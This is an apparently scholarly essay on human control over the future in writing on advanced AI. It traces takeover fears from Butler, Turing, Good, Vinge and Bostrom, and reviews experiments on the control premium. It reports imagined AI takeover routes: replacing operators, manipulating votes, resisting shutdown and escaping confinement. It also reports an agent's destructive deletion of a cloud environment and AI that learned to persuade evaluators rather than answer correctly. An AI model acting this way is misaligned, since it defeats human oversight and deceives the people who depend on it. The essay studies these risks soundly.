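# The wish for human control over the future in writing on advanced AI, and the fear of nonhuman control

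## What does human control over the future mean?

Human control over the future means that human choices, rather than those of other agents, largely determine how the long run goes. It has become a central topic in writing on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because several companies say they intend to build superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially every mental task. Writers in this field disagree about when superintelligence will arrive, what dangers it poses and how to address them, but many demand that humans keep deciding what the future is like and fear that nonhuman agents will decide instead. Others think this fear is misplaced, and a few would welcome AI as humanity's successor.

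The demand for human control and the fear of nonhuman control both appear in the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), released on 22 October by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Almost 65,000 people signed it within the month. They want superintelligence prohibited at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. The accompanying note lists concerns that include "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, describes AI systems coming to operate "outside of anyone's control".

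"Control" means something different in each of these phrases. Building a machine "controllably" is a matter of engineering. When control is listed beside freedom and dignity, it is something people have and could lose. A machine that obeys a tyrant is not outside of "anyone's" control, but that would do little to reassure most of the tyrant's subjects.

### Setting goals and getting them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) says that even long treatments of the subject seldom state what control is. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a state of the world, or a range of states, that someone wants. This excludes luck, so a lottery winner was never in control of winning. It also excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sun rising, even if someone wants them. The definition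 focuses on the person who wants something rather than the thing under control, since a farmer with perfect control of his fields will still go hungry if he cannot cook.

On this account, being in control has four requirements, which the paper illustrates throughout with the examples of a thermostat and a delivery company.

Control requires the ability to set goals and change them. If snow closes a road and a delivery company cannot pick another route, send the parcels by other means or cancel the order, it has lost some control even if every truck still runs. A thermostat is part of how a person controls a room's temperature, but it has no control of its own because the person chooses the 20°C it maintains.

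Control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding, intervening, and then sensing what the intervention changed. Deciding well depends on a reasonably accurate model of the surroundings. Intervening can be indirect. For example, the company shapes what its drivers choose to do by setting routes and paying bonuses.

The control loop needs enough capacity to respond to whatever disturbs it. Chin and colleagues take this idea from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who called it requisite variety. A heater that can handle only mild winters lacks it in a blizzard. So does a heating system that reads the temperature once a year, however powerful its boiler. Unused capacity doesn't help either, as when a boiler is locked at half power.

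Finally, the goals of the parts must agree well enough with the goals of the whole wherever the two affect each other. It is no problem for the company if a driver wants to learn the guitar in the evenings, but it is a problem if he collects his bonus by scanning each parcel at the customer's door and then keeps the parcel.

The last two requirements conflict, which is one reason why control is never total. Strict rules keep drivers in line with the company's goals but leave them less able to deal with a surprise, and loose rules do the reverse. An employer of very capable AI agents would face a sharper version of this trade-off, since the freedom that makes such an agent useful also lets it do things the employer didn't intend.

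To state the definition formally, let *f*(*g*, *s*) be "yes" when a goal *g* is plausible and a system *s* can reliably achieve it, and "no" otherwise. A person or group is in control of *g* if some system *s* is available to them for which *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes". The same people can be in control of one goal and not of another, even where one goal serves the other. For example, a shepherd with a good dog controls where the flock goes without controlling each sheep. The question "Are humans in control?" therefore needs to specify which humans, over what, and how far.

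I think the definition has one weakness. It lets whoever sets the goals make them as small as they like, so a population that has learned to want very little would easily meet it.

Bengio and colleagues' account of personal autonomy, or self-rule, supplies part of what is missing. It requires that people's values be their own rather than the product of manipulation or deception. Chin and colleagues treat the same worry as a failure of alignment, in which a person's everyday goals drift from their deeper ideals. Their approach works as long as the ideals have not drifted too.

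### Two ways of losing control

"Loss of control" can mean that people fail to constrain an AI system, or that humanity loses its power to get what it wants. Most writers use the phrase in the first sense, as Chin and colleagues observe, and they often assume that the first loss would lead to the second, though either can happen without the other.

According to one account, in December 2025 Kiro, a coding agent at Amazon, deleted and rewrote a software environment in the company's cloud service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. By that account, people failed to constrain an AI system, but humanity's power to get what it wants was much the same the following week.

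Even if every AI system obeyed its user exactly, a society could become worse at things it badly wants to do, such as settling disputes and testing claims. Litigants could use AI to fabricate evidence until the courts can no longer cope, and would-be authors could bury research journals in fake submissions. This could happen without any machine slipping its constraints or gaining power. Bengio and colleagues make a related distinction between active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, and passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. Their chapter covers severe cases of active loss, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely that is. Some think human extinction is a plausible result, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring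 will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

The distinction matters in practice because monitoring and shutdown procedures address a machine that does not follow instructions but would not help the courts in the example. It also leaves room for two objections to speaking of control at all. One is that humanity never had control to lose. The other, which the philosopher Sven Nyholm has argued, is that control over an AI system might not always be good.

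Much of the worry about uncontrolled AI concerns misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers or users did not intend and would not endorse. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but the answers were not correct more often. A system may also learn the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Misalignment on this scale is harmless, and people can often contain a misaligned system. Alignment guarantees less than the word suggests, because a system that serves a dictator exactly as he intends is aligned with its user.

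### Three forms of disempowerment

Disempowerment in this debate means a large and lasting loss of humanity's power to shape its own circumstances, whether or not humans also die out. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) divides it into three forms according to the kind of power people would lose.

*Domination* is illegitimate power over others. Power over others is the ability to make people do what they otherwise would not, and it can be acceptable, as when a basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. *Incapacitation* concerns the power to do things, particularly to build a good daily life with food, shelter, friends and some purpose. *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's influence over the direction of civilisation.

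The division shows why powerful AI systems would not necessarily leave humans powerless. One party can gain power to do things without another losing any. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer grows rich, and the patients can do more as well. Bales argues that getting from powerful AI to powerless humans requires further claims, for instance that some AI systems will have goals so broad that they seek resources without limit. He regards the existing arguments for such claims as speculative.

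In one hypothetical future, an AI administration runs all the planet's farms, courts, police and laboratories. Everyone eats well, but nobody votes, and the administration never consults humans about what to do next.

In this scenario, people have homes, friendships and time for whatever they enjoy, so few are incapacitated. The exceptions are those whose idea of a worthwhile life includes holding office or arguing for a law that might pass.

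Disenfranchisement, however, is severe, because the administration alone determines what the laboratories study and whether anyone settles other planets. Bales describes a similar case, in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources and flourish while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. He calls this disenfranchisement, though he grants that some would refuse to call it disempowerment. Small changes to the story matter a good deal. If the administration watches where people move and what they complain about, and adjusts its policies in response, people retain some influence without being consulted. If its human founders wrote the plan it follows, humanity in a sense still directs events, even though nobody now alive has a say.

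Domination is the hardest of the three to judge. The administration could compel anyone to do anything, and on a view Bales takes from Philip Pettit, a theorist of republican freedom, holding such power can dominate people even if the holder never uses it. Bales concentrates on power that AI systems actually exercise, and whether that power dominates people depends on what makes it legitimate. If it is enough that people benefit, the administration does not dominate them. If the power must be exercised *for* their benefit, an administration that feeds people out of concern for them does not dominate them, but one that feeds them to keep them quiet does. Bales leans towards this stricter test, and adds that one may weigh the harm of domination against its accompanying benefits.

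So two people can agree on every fact about this world and still disagree about whether it is acceptable, because one judges it by people's everyday lives and the other by whether people have a say in how they are governed.

### Who is "humanity"?

Disenfranchisement in Bales's sense happens to the species. If one human dictator decided the course of civilisation on a whim, humanity would not count as disenfranchised, although nearly every human would be powerless. Human control over the future is compatible with much misery and injustice among humans.

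It is also doubtful whether humanity can set goals at all. Chin and colleagues concede that it has "no defined locus of authority" and no explicit objectives. Its apparent goals emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and copying one another. They still think it makes sense to describe humanity as in control, and their best example is the ozone layer. Scientists detected that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer has been recovering. This is a complete loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, but the case is unusually favourable because it had a measurable problem and a specific remedy. Humanity has no comparable loop for deciding how many people there should be in a thousand years, or whether minds should run on silicon.

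The definition at the start therefore requires only that human choices largely settle the future, not that humans share a common will. Conflicting choices that produce a result nobody wanted still satisfy it. Many people who ask for human control surely want something more demanding, such as democratic control or control by their own country. Either way, any one person in a population of over eight billion has only a tiny share in directing civilisation. For almost everyone, human control over the future means control by other humans, and anyone arguing for it has to explain why that is better than control by something else.

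### Motives and reasons

Someone who asks why people want human control may be asking about their motives, which cause them to hold the view, or about reasons, which count in favour of the view whoever holds it. For example, a woman might sign the *Statement on Superintelligence* because losing her job to software left her feeling helpless. That feeling is her motive, but when asked to defend her signature, she gives the reason that nobody yet knows how to check what a superintelligence would do before switching it on. The strength of that reason depends on the state of the science, not on her job. An engineer who opposes the prohibition may likewise be motivated by love of his work, and may also argue that delay would lead to deaths that better medicine could prevent. Sometimes motive and reason coincide, as when someone signs because the evidence convinced them. Finding out whether they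 coincide takes evidence about the person, while judging the reason takes evidence about AI and an argument about what matters.

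## When did writers begin to fear that machines would take control?

The fear that machines might take control from humans was in print by 13 June 1863, when *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in the colony who later became a novelist. Stories about artificial servants are far older. The Royal Society traces them back at least to Homer's *Iliad*, in which golden handmaids help the god Hephaestus to walk, but they never turn on him. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is closer to Butler's idea. Frankenstein destroys the half-finished mate of his creature because he fears that their descendants could threaten humankind, though the creature is flesh and blood rather than a machine.

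### A rival species

Butler, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, treated machinery as a new kingdom of life that was developing much faster than plants or animals. In his account, people select among machines by keeping and improving the useful ones, as nature selects among animals. He compared the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, a remnant of the broad base of older pipes, to a rudimentary organ. Because people were giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves, he concluded that humans were creating their own successors and would in time become "the inferior race".

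Butler predicted a surprisingly comfortable life for this inferior race. Machines would depend on people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce, so they would treat people as people treat horses and dogs. Humans would probably be better off than before, losing only their supremacy. Butler still wanted every machine destroyed immediately, and he added that if readers thought this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

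Butler was joking, so it is hard to tell how much of this he feared. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, reads the longer version of the letter in Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) as a satire on Darwin's theory of evolution.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) depicted extermination rather than the comfortable captivity of earlier stories. It introduced the word "robot", from *robota*, Czech for the forced labour serfs owed their lords. Čapek's robots are workers made of artificial flesh, sold to employers and armies around the world by a firm called Rossum's Universal Robots. They rise up and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. Nobody in the play finds a remedy that works. The firm's director plans to give each country robots of a different colour and language, so that they will hate one another too much to unite. Another character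 burns the formula for making robots, but this saves nobody and leaves the robots unable to replace themselves.

In a 1951 BBC broadcast, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. In another broadcast that year, he said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, they should "as a species, feel greatly humbled". He added that pigs or rats might also overtake humans one day, but that a machine could do so within the next thousand years.

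Turing proposed no remedy and may not have wanted one. Gonçalves argues that Turing was being ironic with a serious purpose, and that his targets were intellectuals who feared for their own standing. In a 1950 paper, Turing had written that people like to believe humans are necessarily superior, because then they are in no danger of losing their "commanding position". He thought the feeling was probably strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking more than others do. Gonçalves reads Turing as hoping that learning machines, each taught by an individual owner, would help spread power more widely. Other writers take the broadcasts at face value. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, for example, Wilks (2019) calls the remark about being humbled a warning.

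In both Butler's and Turing's accounts, people lose their rank to machines, and the machines don't have to hurt anyone for this to happen. In Turing's first broadcast, people lose it even while they can still switch the machines off.

### Machines that do what they are told

Other writers feared machines that follow orders. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, summarises the plot of Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947). In the story, machines are instructed to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They do this by interfering in every part of human life, and they lobotomise anyone who resists.

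Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, turned this kind of story into an argument about engineering. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described checkers programs that learned from earlier games which features of a position mattered most. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could clearly beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that people were wrong to say that a machine can put out only what someone has put in. They were also wrong to assume that they could always step in, because a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands what it is doing.

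People therefore need both a working switch and the knowledge of when to use it. Wiener compared those who lack that knowledge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. In the terms of Chin and colleagues' control loop, they can intervene but cannot sense. In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, a machine that learned to fight by playing war games might win by the rules of those games even if the country did not survive.

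Wiener's remedy was for people to make sure in advance that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want, and to keep their understanding of the machine in step with its performance. He still held the older fear of machine dominance, which he thought was coming nearer, and he complained that the public had dismissed Butler's predictions too easily.

### From docile machines to a lost future

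The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War, wanted people to build such machines soon. Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good opens his best-known paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good (1966) defined this as a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

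This proviso is demanding because people would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, and so would have to trust its advice before they could check it.

By 1970 Good was warning against relying on simple safeguards. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he responded to people who proposed standing ready to cut the machine's power. He said the machine could recommend who should operate it, then replace those operators with robots, and that it could encourage ridicule of its opponents and later imprison them. He concluded that people should watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians, and called for an association to study the problem. His longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

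A government might also hand over control knowingly. In a 1966 passage quoted by lukeprog, the writer Cade imagined nations using superhuman machines to decide policy. A government would get worse decisions if it restricted what its machine could know, but without such restrictions it would surrender the country to the machine's judgment. A nation that refused to use these machines risked domination by nations that did.

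*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) rejected most of the safeguards proposed at the time. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and thought a ban would only ensure that someone else built it first. He argued that confinement would fail because a machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to come up with advice that would also set it free. Built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour machines without them.

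Vinge feared human extinction, but he suspected it might be worse if larger minds used minds of human ability as components, some of them so single-minded that people today would put them in a mental hospital. He recommended giving more attention to another route to superhuman intelligence, in which people reach it themselves through closer links with computers. The first steps he proposed were modest, such as letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. In the long run, though, this route changes what human control means, because the people in charge might no longer be recognisably human.

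The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the worry more systematic in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, and that most goals would give it a reason to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off. It could therefore end human control, as Butler predicted, without hating anyone or caring about its rank. Bostrom's remedies either limit what a machine can do or shape its goals. In *A new control problem?*, Nyholm (2022) finds both ideas in Elon Musk's 2021 presentation of a humanoid robot, which Musk promised would be friendly, weak enough to overpower and slow enough to outrun.

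In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell named the danger of badly chosen goals after King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. He compared humans facing superior machines to gorillas, whose fate now depends on humans. He proposed that designers stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine uncertain about what people wanted would have a reason to let them switch it off, because the attempt would be evidence that it had misunderstood them.

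In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, another philosopher, defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and put the chance of one from misaligned AI at about one in ten over the next century. Such a catastrophe could leave people alive, perhaps even in comfort, but permanently unable to choose a better future. This loss is larger than the loss of supremacy over the earth that Butler described, because it includes everything that people and their descendants might achieve over millions of years. Ord wanted humanity first to reduce all such risks to a low level and keep them there, and then to spend a long time reflecting on what future it wants.

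### Technology without minds

Part of Butler's complaint applies even to machines that don't think. He said that every day more men were becoming slaves who tended machines, and many factory workers of 1863 might have agreed.

The political theorist Langdon Winner examined a long line of such complaints in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). The writers he discussed, among them Jacques Ellul and Lewis Mumford, held that technology had escaped human control, though they did not mean that machines had wills of their own. In Winner's account, people adopt technologies for limited purposes, and the effects accumulate in ways that nobody chose. People then adjust their aims to suit the means they already have, which Winner called reverse adaptation. Residents of a city built around the car, for example, come to want whatever keeps the cars moving. They still set goals and reach them, but the roads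 strongly influence which goals they set. As a remedy, Winner proposed deliberately taking a technology apart, or doing without it for a time, to learn what had come to depend on it.

Both traditions draw on Butler's letter. Rekveld notes in *darwin among the machines* that Mumford discussed it in *The Myth of the Machine* (1970). Szollosy goes further in *Living machines in our cultural imagination* and argues that the demonising of robots and AI illustrates two-hundred-year-old fears about the Enlightenment and industrialisation. If so, some of the fear of AI would exist even if nobody expected machines to think.

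Winner's account, however, does not consider how a machine with a mind could resist human decisions. Cars cannot stop a city that regrets its roads from voting for trams, but Good's machine would foresee the vote and try to change the result by recommending a different electoral system.

### Masters and slaves

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works about AI and sorts the hopes and fears in them into four matching pairs. The hope for a much longer life goes with the fear of losing one's identity, and the hope for a life free of work goes with the fear of becoming redundant. People hope that AI will fulfil their desires, and fear that they will then have no use for one another. The last pair is the hope of using AI to gain power over others and the fear that it will rise up against its users. In each pair, the hope can turn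 into the fear when people lose control of the technology.

The survey classifies what appears in books and films, so it cannot show how many people share these feelings. *Scary Robots*, a study of the British public, therefore asked people to evaluate all eight ideas. Its respondents' complaint was closer to Winner's than to Čapek's. They felt that they had no control over how AI develops, and they blamed the power of companies and governments or thought that technology takes its own course.

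Many critics read robot revolts as stories about slavery, and the vocabulary of the primary texts supports them. Butler, writing in the middle of the American Civil War, ended his letter with talk of slaves, servitude and bondage. Vinge called the dream of safely obedient machines a dream of "a willing slave". Wiener, in a passage of his article headed "Man and Slave", argued that slavery is self-contradictory as well as cruel, because masters want slaves who are both intelligent and subservient, and nobody can be completely both. He thought a clever Greek slave must often have controlled what his duller Roman master did. Good's machine is much like that slave, because it gets its way by recommending its own operators.

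In a 2017 essay for *Aeon*, the philosopher Stephen Cave extended this reading to empire. He argued that Western men long justified their rule over others by claiming superior intelligence, so it is natural for them to fear a machine with more of it. H. G. Wells explicitly made a similar connection in *The War of the Worlds* (1898), comparing his Martian invaders to the Europeans who had destroyed the Tasmanians. Čapek's director also behaves like a colonial governor when he plans to set robots of different colours against one another. The connection to empire is less certain in Butler's case. He published his letter in a settlers' newspaper a month before British troops invaded Māori land in the Waikato, but it compares future humans to domestic animals and does not mention Māori.

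This reading suits *R.U.R.* much better than Wiener's bottle factory, where nothing has a grievance. Enslaved people rebelled because they had interests that slavery violated. It is an open question whether a machine would have such interests, and we cannot settle it from the history of slavery. The comparison also raises a worry about the people who want control. Nyholm argues that the more a robot resembles a human being, the more troubling it is to want complete control over it, because controlling it symbolises controlling a person.

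### Why the theme keeps returning

The basic argument may recur because it is so easy to think of. Humans dominate other animals largely through intelligence, so they may lose that dominance if machines become more intelligent than they are. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a striking overlap between Wiener's article and the forum's own discussions, which suggests that some members had reached the same ideas without reading him. In 1966 both Cade and the novelist D. F. Jones described an international contest that ends with a machine in charge. Neither example proves independent discovery, because ideas can circulate without their author's name, and the Cold War may have influenced both Cade and Jones.

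Inherited stories are another possible cause of the fear. Wiener used the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until it nearly drowns him, and Russell used Midas. Dihal points out in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which he invented as a storytelling device, appeared in a US Navy report. But old stories mostly provide illustrations. Wiener's point about speed and feedback would be just as strong without the broom. Many of the oldest tales, including that of Midas, also do not involve a takeover.

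Copying is the easiest of these explanations to document. Turing cited Butler in 1950 and 1951, and his mother thought *Erewhon* had possibly set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. Wiener also cited Butler. Good had discussed intelligent machines with Turing during the war. Vinge quoted Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, and Bostrom later quoted the same paragraph. *Mocking AI Panic* traces the word "superseded" from Butler through Turing to a warning by the physicist Stephen Hawking, although one shared word is weak evidence of copying.

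Later writers have also made Turing and Good sound more alike than they were by quoting them selectively. Nyholm and lukeprog both end their quotation from Turing just before he names *Erewhon*, so readers see a plain prediction without the reference to a satire. Barrat observes that people who quote Good usually omit his condition that the machine be docile and his claim that human survival depends on building it early.

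Copying best explains why the same passages and phrases recur, and the argument's simplicity helps explain why later writers thought them worth repeating. Most of these writers had read some of the others, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than nine independent discoveries would be. But the copying is no reason to think they were wrong, since people also copy good arguments.

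## Why do people want control even when it costs them?

Shared sources and old stories help explain how the fear of losing control passed from one writer to another, but not why readers were receptive to it. People may want control for its own sake. If so, they would dislike handing decisions to a machine even if it decided better than they did. Psychologists and economists have studied the wish for control for about fifty years, mostly with lotteries, quizzes and small sums of money.

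### Feeling in control of chance

The psychologist Ellen Langer ran the best-known experiment on this subject. Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the objective odds justify. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe how she sold office workers $1 lottery tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven workers picked their own card, and the other 26 were each handed a match for a card someone had picked. Before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. Workers who had chosen their card asked for an average of $8.67, compared with $1.96 for the others.

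In another of Langer's studies, some participants learned their three lottery numbers over successive days and others learned all three at once. She then offered to exchange everyone's ticket for one in a different lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

A high asking price doesn't prove that someone expects to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, point out that the workers may have picked players they liked, or dreaded selling a ticket that then won. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people and published their plans for each before collecting the data. In the first nine, people who chose their own lottery option or chocolate did not expect a better result than people who were given one at random. The measures could detect a real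 advantage. When some numbers had better odds than others, choosers bet an average of 25 cents of a 50-cent bonus and non-choosers bet 20, but when all the numbers had equal odds, both groups bet 18.

In some later experiments, people who chose did give themselves slightly better odds. With a prize hidden in one of three boxes, they put the chance that their own box held it at 35.6%, against 32.1% for people whose box was selected at random. However, when Klusowski and colleagues asked some people before any box was selected, between a quarter and a third already thought some boxes were more likely to win. People with such a hunch naturally pick the box they favour, so choosing reveals an illusion they already had rather than causing it.

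Clark and Wohl find this convincing but doubt that it weakens Langer's broader idea much. Lottery players who choose family birthdays also start out believing that those numbers are special. Another of her findings has held up better. In *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, Langer and Roth (1975) studied how early wins in a game of pure chance affect people's sense of control over it. An online replication in 2022 found the effect again, though it was smaller than expected.

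A false belief in control can still do people good. Clark and Wohl cite an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can make them very anxious. Patients who believed they could reduce the gas by turning a dial had milder symptoms, even though the dial did nothing.

### Having control and wanting it

Psychologists use different questionnaires to measure how much control people think they have and how much they want. Julian Rotter's locus of control scale (1966) measures how far people think that what happens to them depends on what they do (an internal locus) rather than on luck or powerful others (an external locus). On Burger and Cooper's desirability of control scale (1979), people rate how much they agree with 20 statements about such things as making their own decisions, taking the lead and avoiding situations in which others are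 in charge.

*On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) found that, in an international sample of 543 people, those who felt more in control of their lives (a more internal "locus of control") had more positive attitudes to AI, partly because they were also more inclined to overlook its dangers. Perhaps they expect to stay in control of AI as well. The finding is a correlation between questionnaire answers, and the survey measured how much control people felt they had, which may differ from how much they wanted.

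### What people pay to decide

A wish for control is different from an illusion of control. A gambler who believes he is luckier when he throws the dice himself should hand them over once he is convinced that he isn't. But if he simply likes throwing, he can accept the odds and still keep the dice. The expected gain he is willing to give up in order to decide for himself is his control premium.

It is hard to measure how much people value control for its own sake, because they also keep decisions for ordinary reasons, such as thinking they will decide better. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, addressed this with a game in which participants could keep a decision or delegate it to a partner. Participants stated the terms on which they would delegate, and their answers identified two gambles, one from keeping the decision and one from delegating it,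 that they treated as equally good. Later the same people valued both gambles as plain lotteries with no decision attached. A large majority put a higher value on the gamble that came from delegating, so they had evidently been accepting a worse gamble in order to keep the decision.

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants preview quiz questions for themselves and for a partner, and estimate how likely each of them was to answer correctly. Participants then chose whether to stake money on their own answer or on their partner's. By their own estimates, betting on themselves was the more profitable choice 56.4% of the time, but they bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings from these bets.

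People varied a lot around that average. In a 2012 working paper on the same project, with 108 participants and slightly different figures, Owens and colleagues report that the most common premium was zero. On their stricter measure, 18 of the 69 people whose choices were consistent enough to analyse paid to keep control, and six paid to avoid it. Many of the rest wanted control only when it was free. Of the 26 people with a premium of zero who faced a choice between equal odds, 19 bet on themselves every time.

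In both of these studies, the alternative to deciding was to rely on another person. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, replaced that person with an algorithm. They analysed the decisions of 50 people who repeatedly chose between two shapes, one of which won £10 or, in half the trials, avoided a loss of £10. The results were random, so participants could only guess. Before each choice they could delegate to an algorithm, knowing its success rate and its fee, which they paid only if it was right. The algorithm was the better bet in half the trials, but participants delegated in only about 29%. They kept the choice in nearly half the trials where they should have delegated, but delegated in only about 5% of those where they should have kept it.

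For example, suppose an algorithm finds the winning shape 90% of the time and charges £1 whenever it does.

- Delegating is worth 0.9 × (£10 − £1) = £8.10 on average.
- Guessing is worth 0.5 × £10 = £5.
- A participant who is equally willing to delegate or to guess therefore has a control premium of £8.10 − £5 = £3.10.

The average participant's premium was £3.15 when playing for gains, almost the same as in this example, and £4.18 when trying to avoid losses. Part of each premium came from overconfidence, because participants thought on average that they guessed right about 57% of the time. Someone who believes that expects £5.70 from guessing, so the premium in the example falls to £2.40. After the same correction for each participant's own belief, the average premiums were £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses.

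These premiums, which sound large for a choice between two meaningless shapes, cost participants little money. The researchers paid each participant only the average result of ten randomly selected trials, and keeping too many choices reduced that average by about 70 pence. People might give up control more readily if keeping it cost them a month's wages.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also think that participants knew what they were giving up, because their estimates of how well they had delegated were accurate on average. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants could have judged their overall performance correctly without knowing which choices were mistakes, just as a student can guess her exam score without knowing which answers she got wrong.

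### Why deciding might feel valuable

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues offer three explanations for the premium. People usually know their own needs better than others do, so valuing choice is a good rule of thumb, and people may follow it even where it doesn't apply. Valuing the results of our own actions may also help us learn, since we can repeat an action that worked. People may also dislike the extra uncertainty of relying on someone else. Owens and colleagues tested the third explanation by telling some participants more about their partner's ability and the difficulty of the partner's questions, but the average person's premium did not shrink.

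For the debate about AI, the rule of thumb is the most interesting explanation, because its value depends on who would decide instead. It works well when that is a stranger. It would work less well when that is a system that knows your needs better than you do, though people might still feel inclined to follow it.

The wish to decide also depends on what is at stake. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found no difference between gains and losses, but *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2020) found that having a choice made people more satisfied with gains but not with losses. Meemann's *On the economic value of decision rights* found that the value people put on deciding varied with the size of the stakes, the risk and the domain. Sometimes people would rather not choose. When Klusowski and colleagues let 152 people either pick one of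 several identical-looking chocolates or have one picked at random, 69% preferred the random pick.

### A small say over an algorithm

People who refuse to hand a decision over completely may be happy to share it. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), people made forecasts for money and chose between using their own forecasts and those of a statistical model that they knew made mistakes. Far more of them chose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference to their choice.

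*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* attributes people's desire for control, even when it costs them, to a wish to have had a hand in the result. If so, this wish is much easier to satisfy than a demand for control in the sense of reliably achieving one's goals. Someone who can move an algorithm's forecast by two points has a hand in it, even though the algorithm still largely determines the forecast. A company could make an AI system more popular by adding a setting that barely changes what the system does. Clark and Wohl observe that most people will hammer on a lift's "door close" button even when they know it is disconnected.

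People sometimes prefer to have less control, particularly when control brings blame. Owens and colleagues mention experiments in which people used a go-between to shift the blame for a harmful decision. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, found something similar when people instructed machine agents on tasks where cheating paid. People asked for cheating more often when they could give the machine a broad goal instead of exact instructions. For them, part of the attraction of delegating was not having to spell out what they wanted.

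### Looking for order elsewhere

When people can't change their circumstances, they may try to see them as orderly. The psychologist Aaron Kay and his colleagues developed this idea into compensatory control theory. In their view, people need to believe the world is not random, and feeling personally in control is one way to meet that need. People who lose that feeling compensate by putting more faith in an outside source of order, such as a god or a government.

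In one experiment from *God and the Government* (2008), Kay and colleagues asked people to recall a recent good event that they either had or had not controlled. Those who recalled an event they had not controlled then expressed more belief in a God who controls what happens.

Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2018), in *Compensatory Control and Religious Beliefs*, repeated this experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. Kay was one of the researchers, and it was a registered replication, meaning the journal reviewed the method before anyone knew the result. Recalling a lack of control did not increase belief in a controlling God in either country. Americans who generally felt less in control of their lives believed in such a God more strongly, but the Dutch participants showed no such link. A lasting sense of powerlessness may therefore go with religious belief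 in some places, though a correlation cannot show which causes which. The experiment did not test whether powerless people put more faith in governments.

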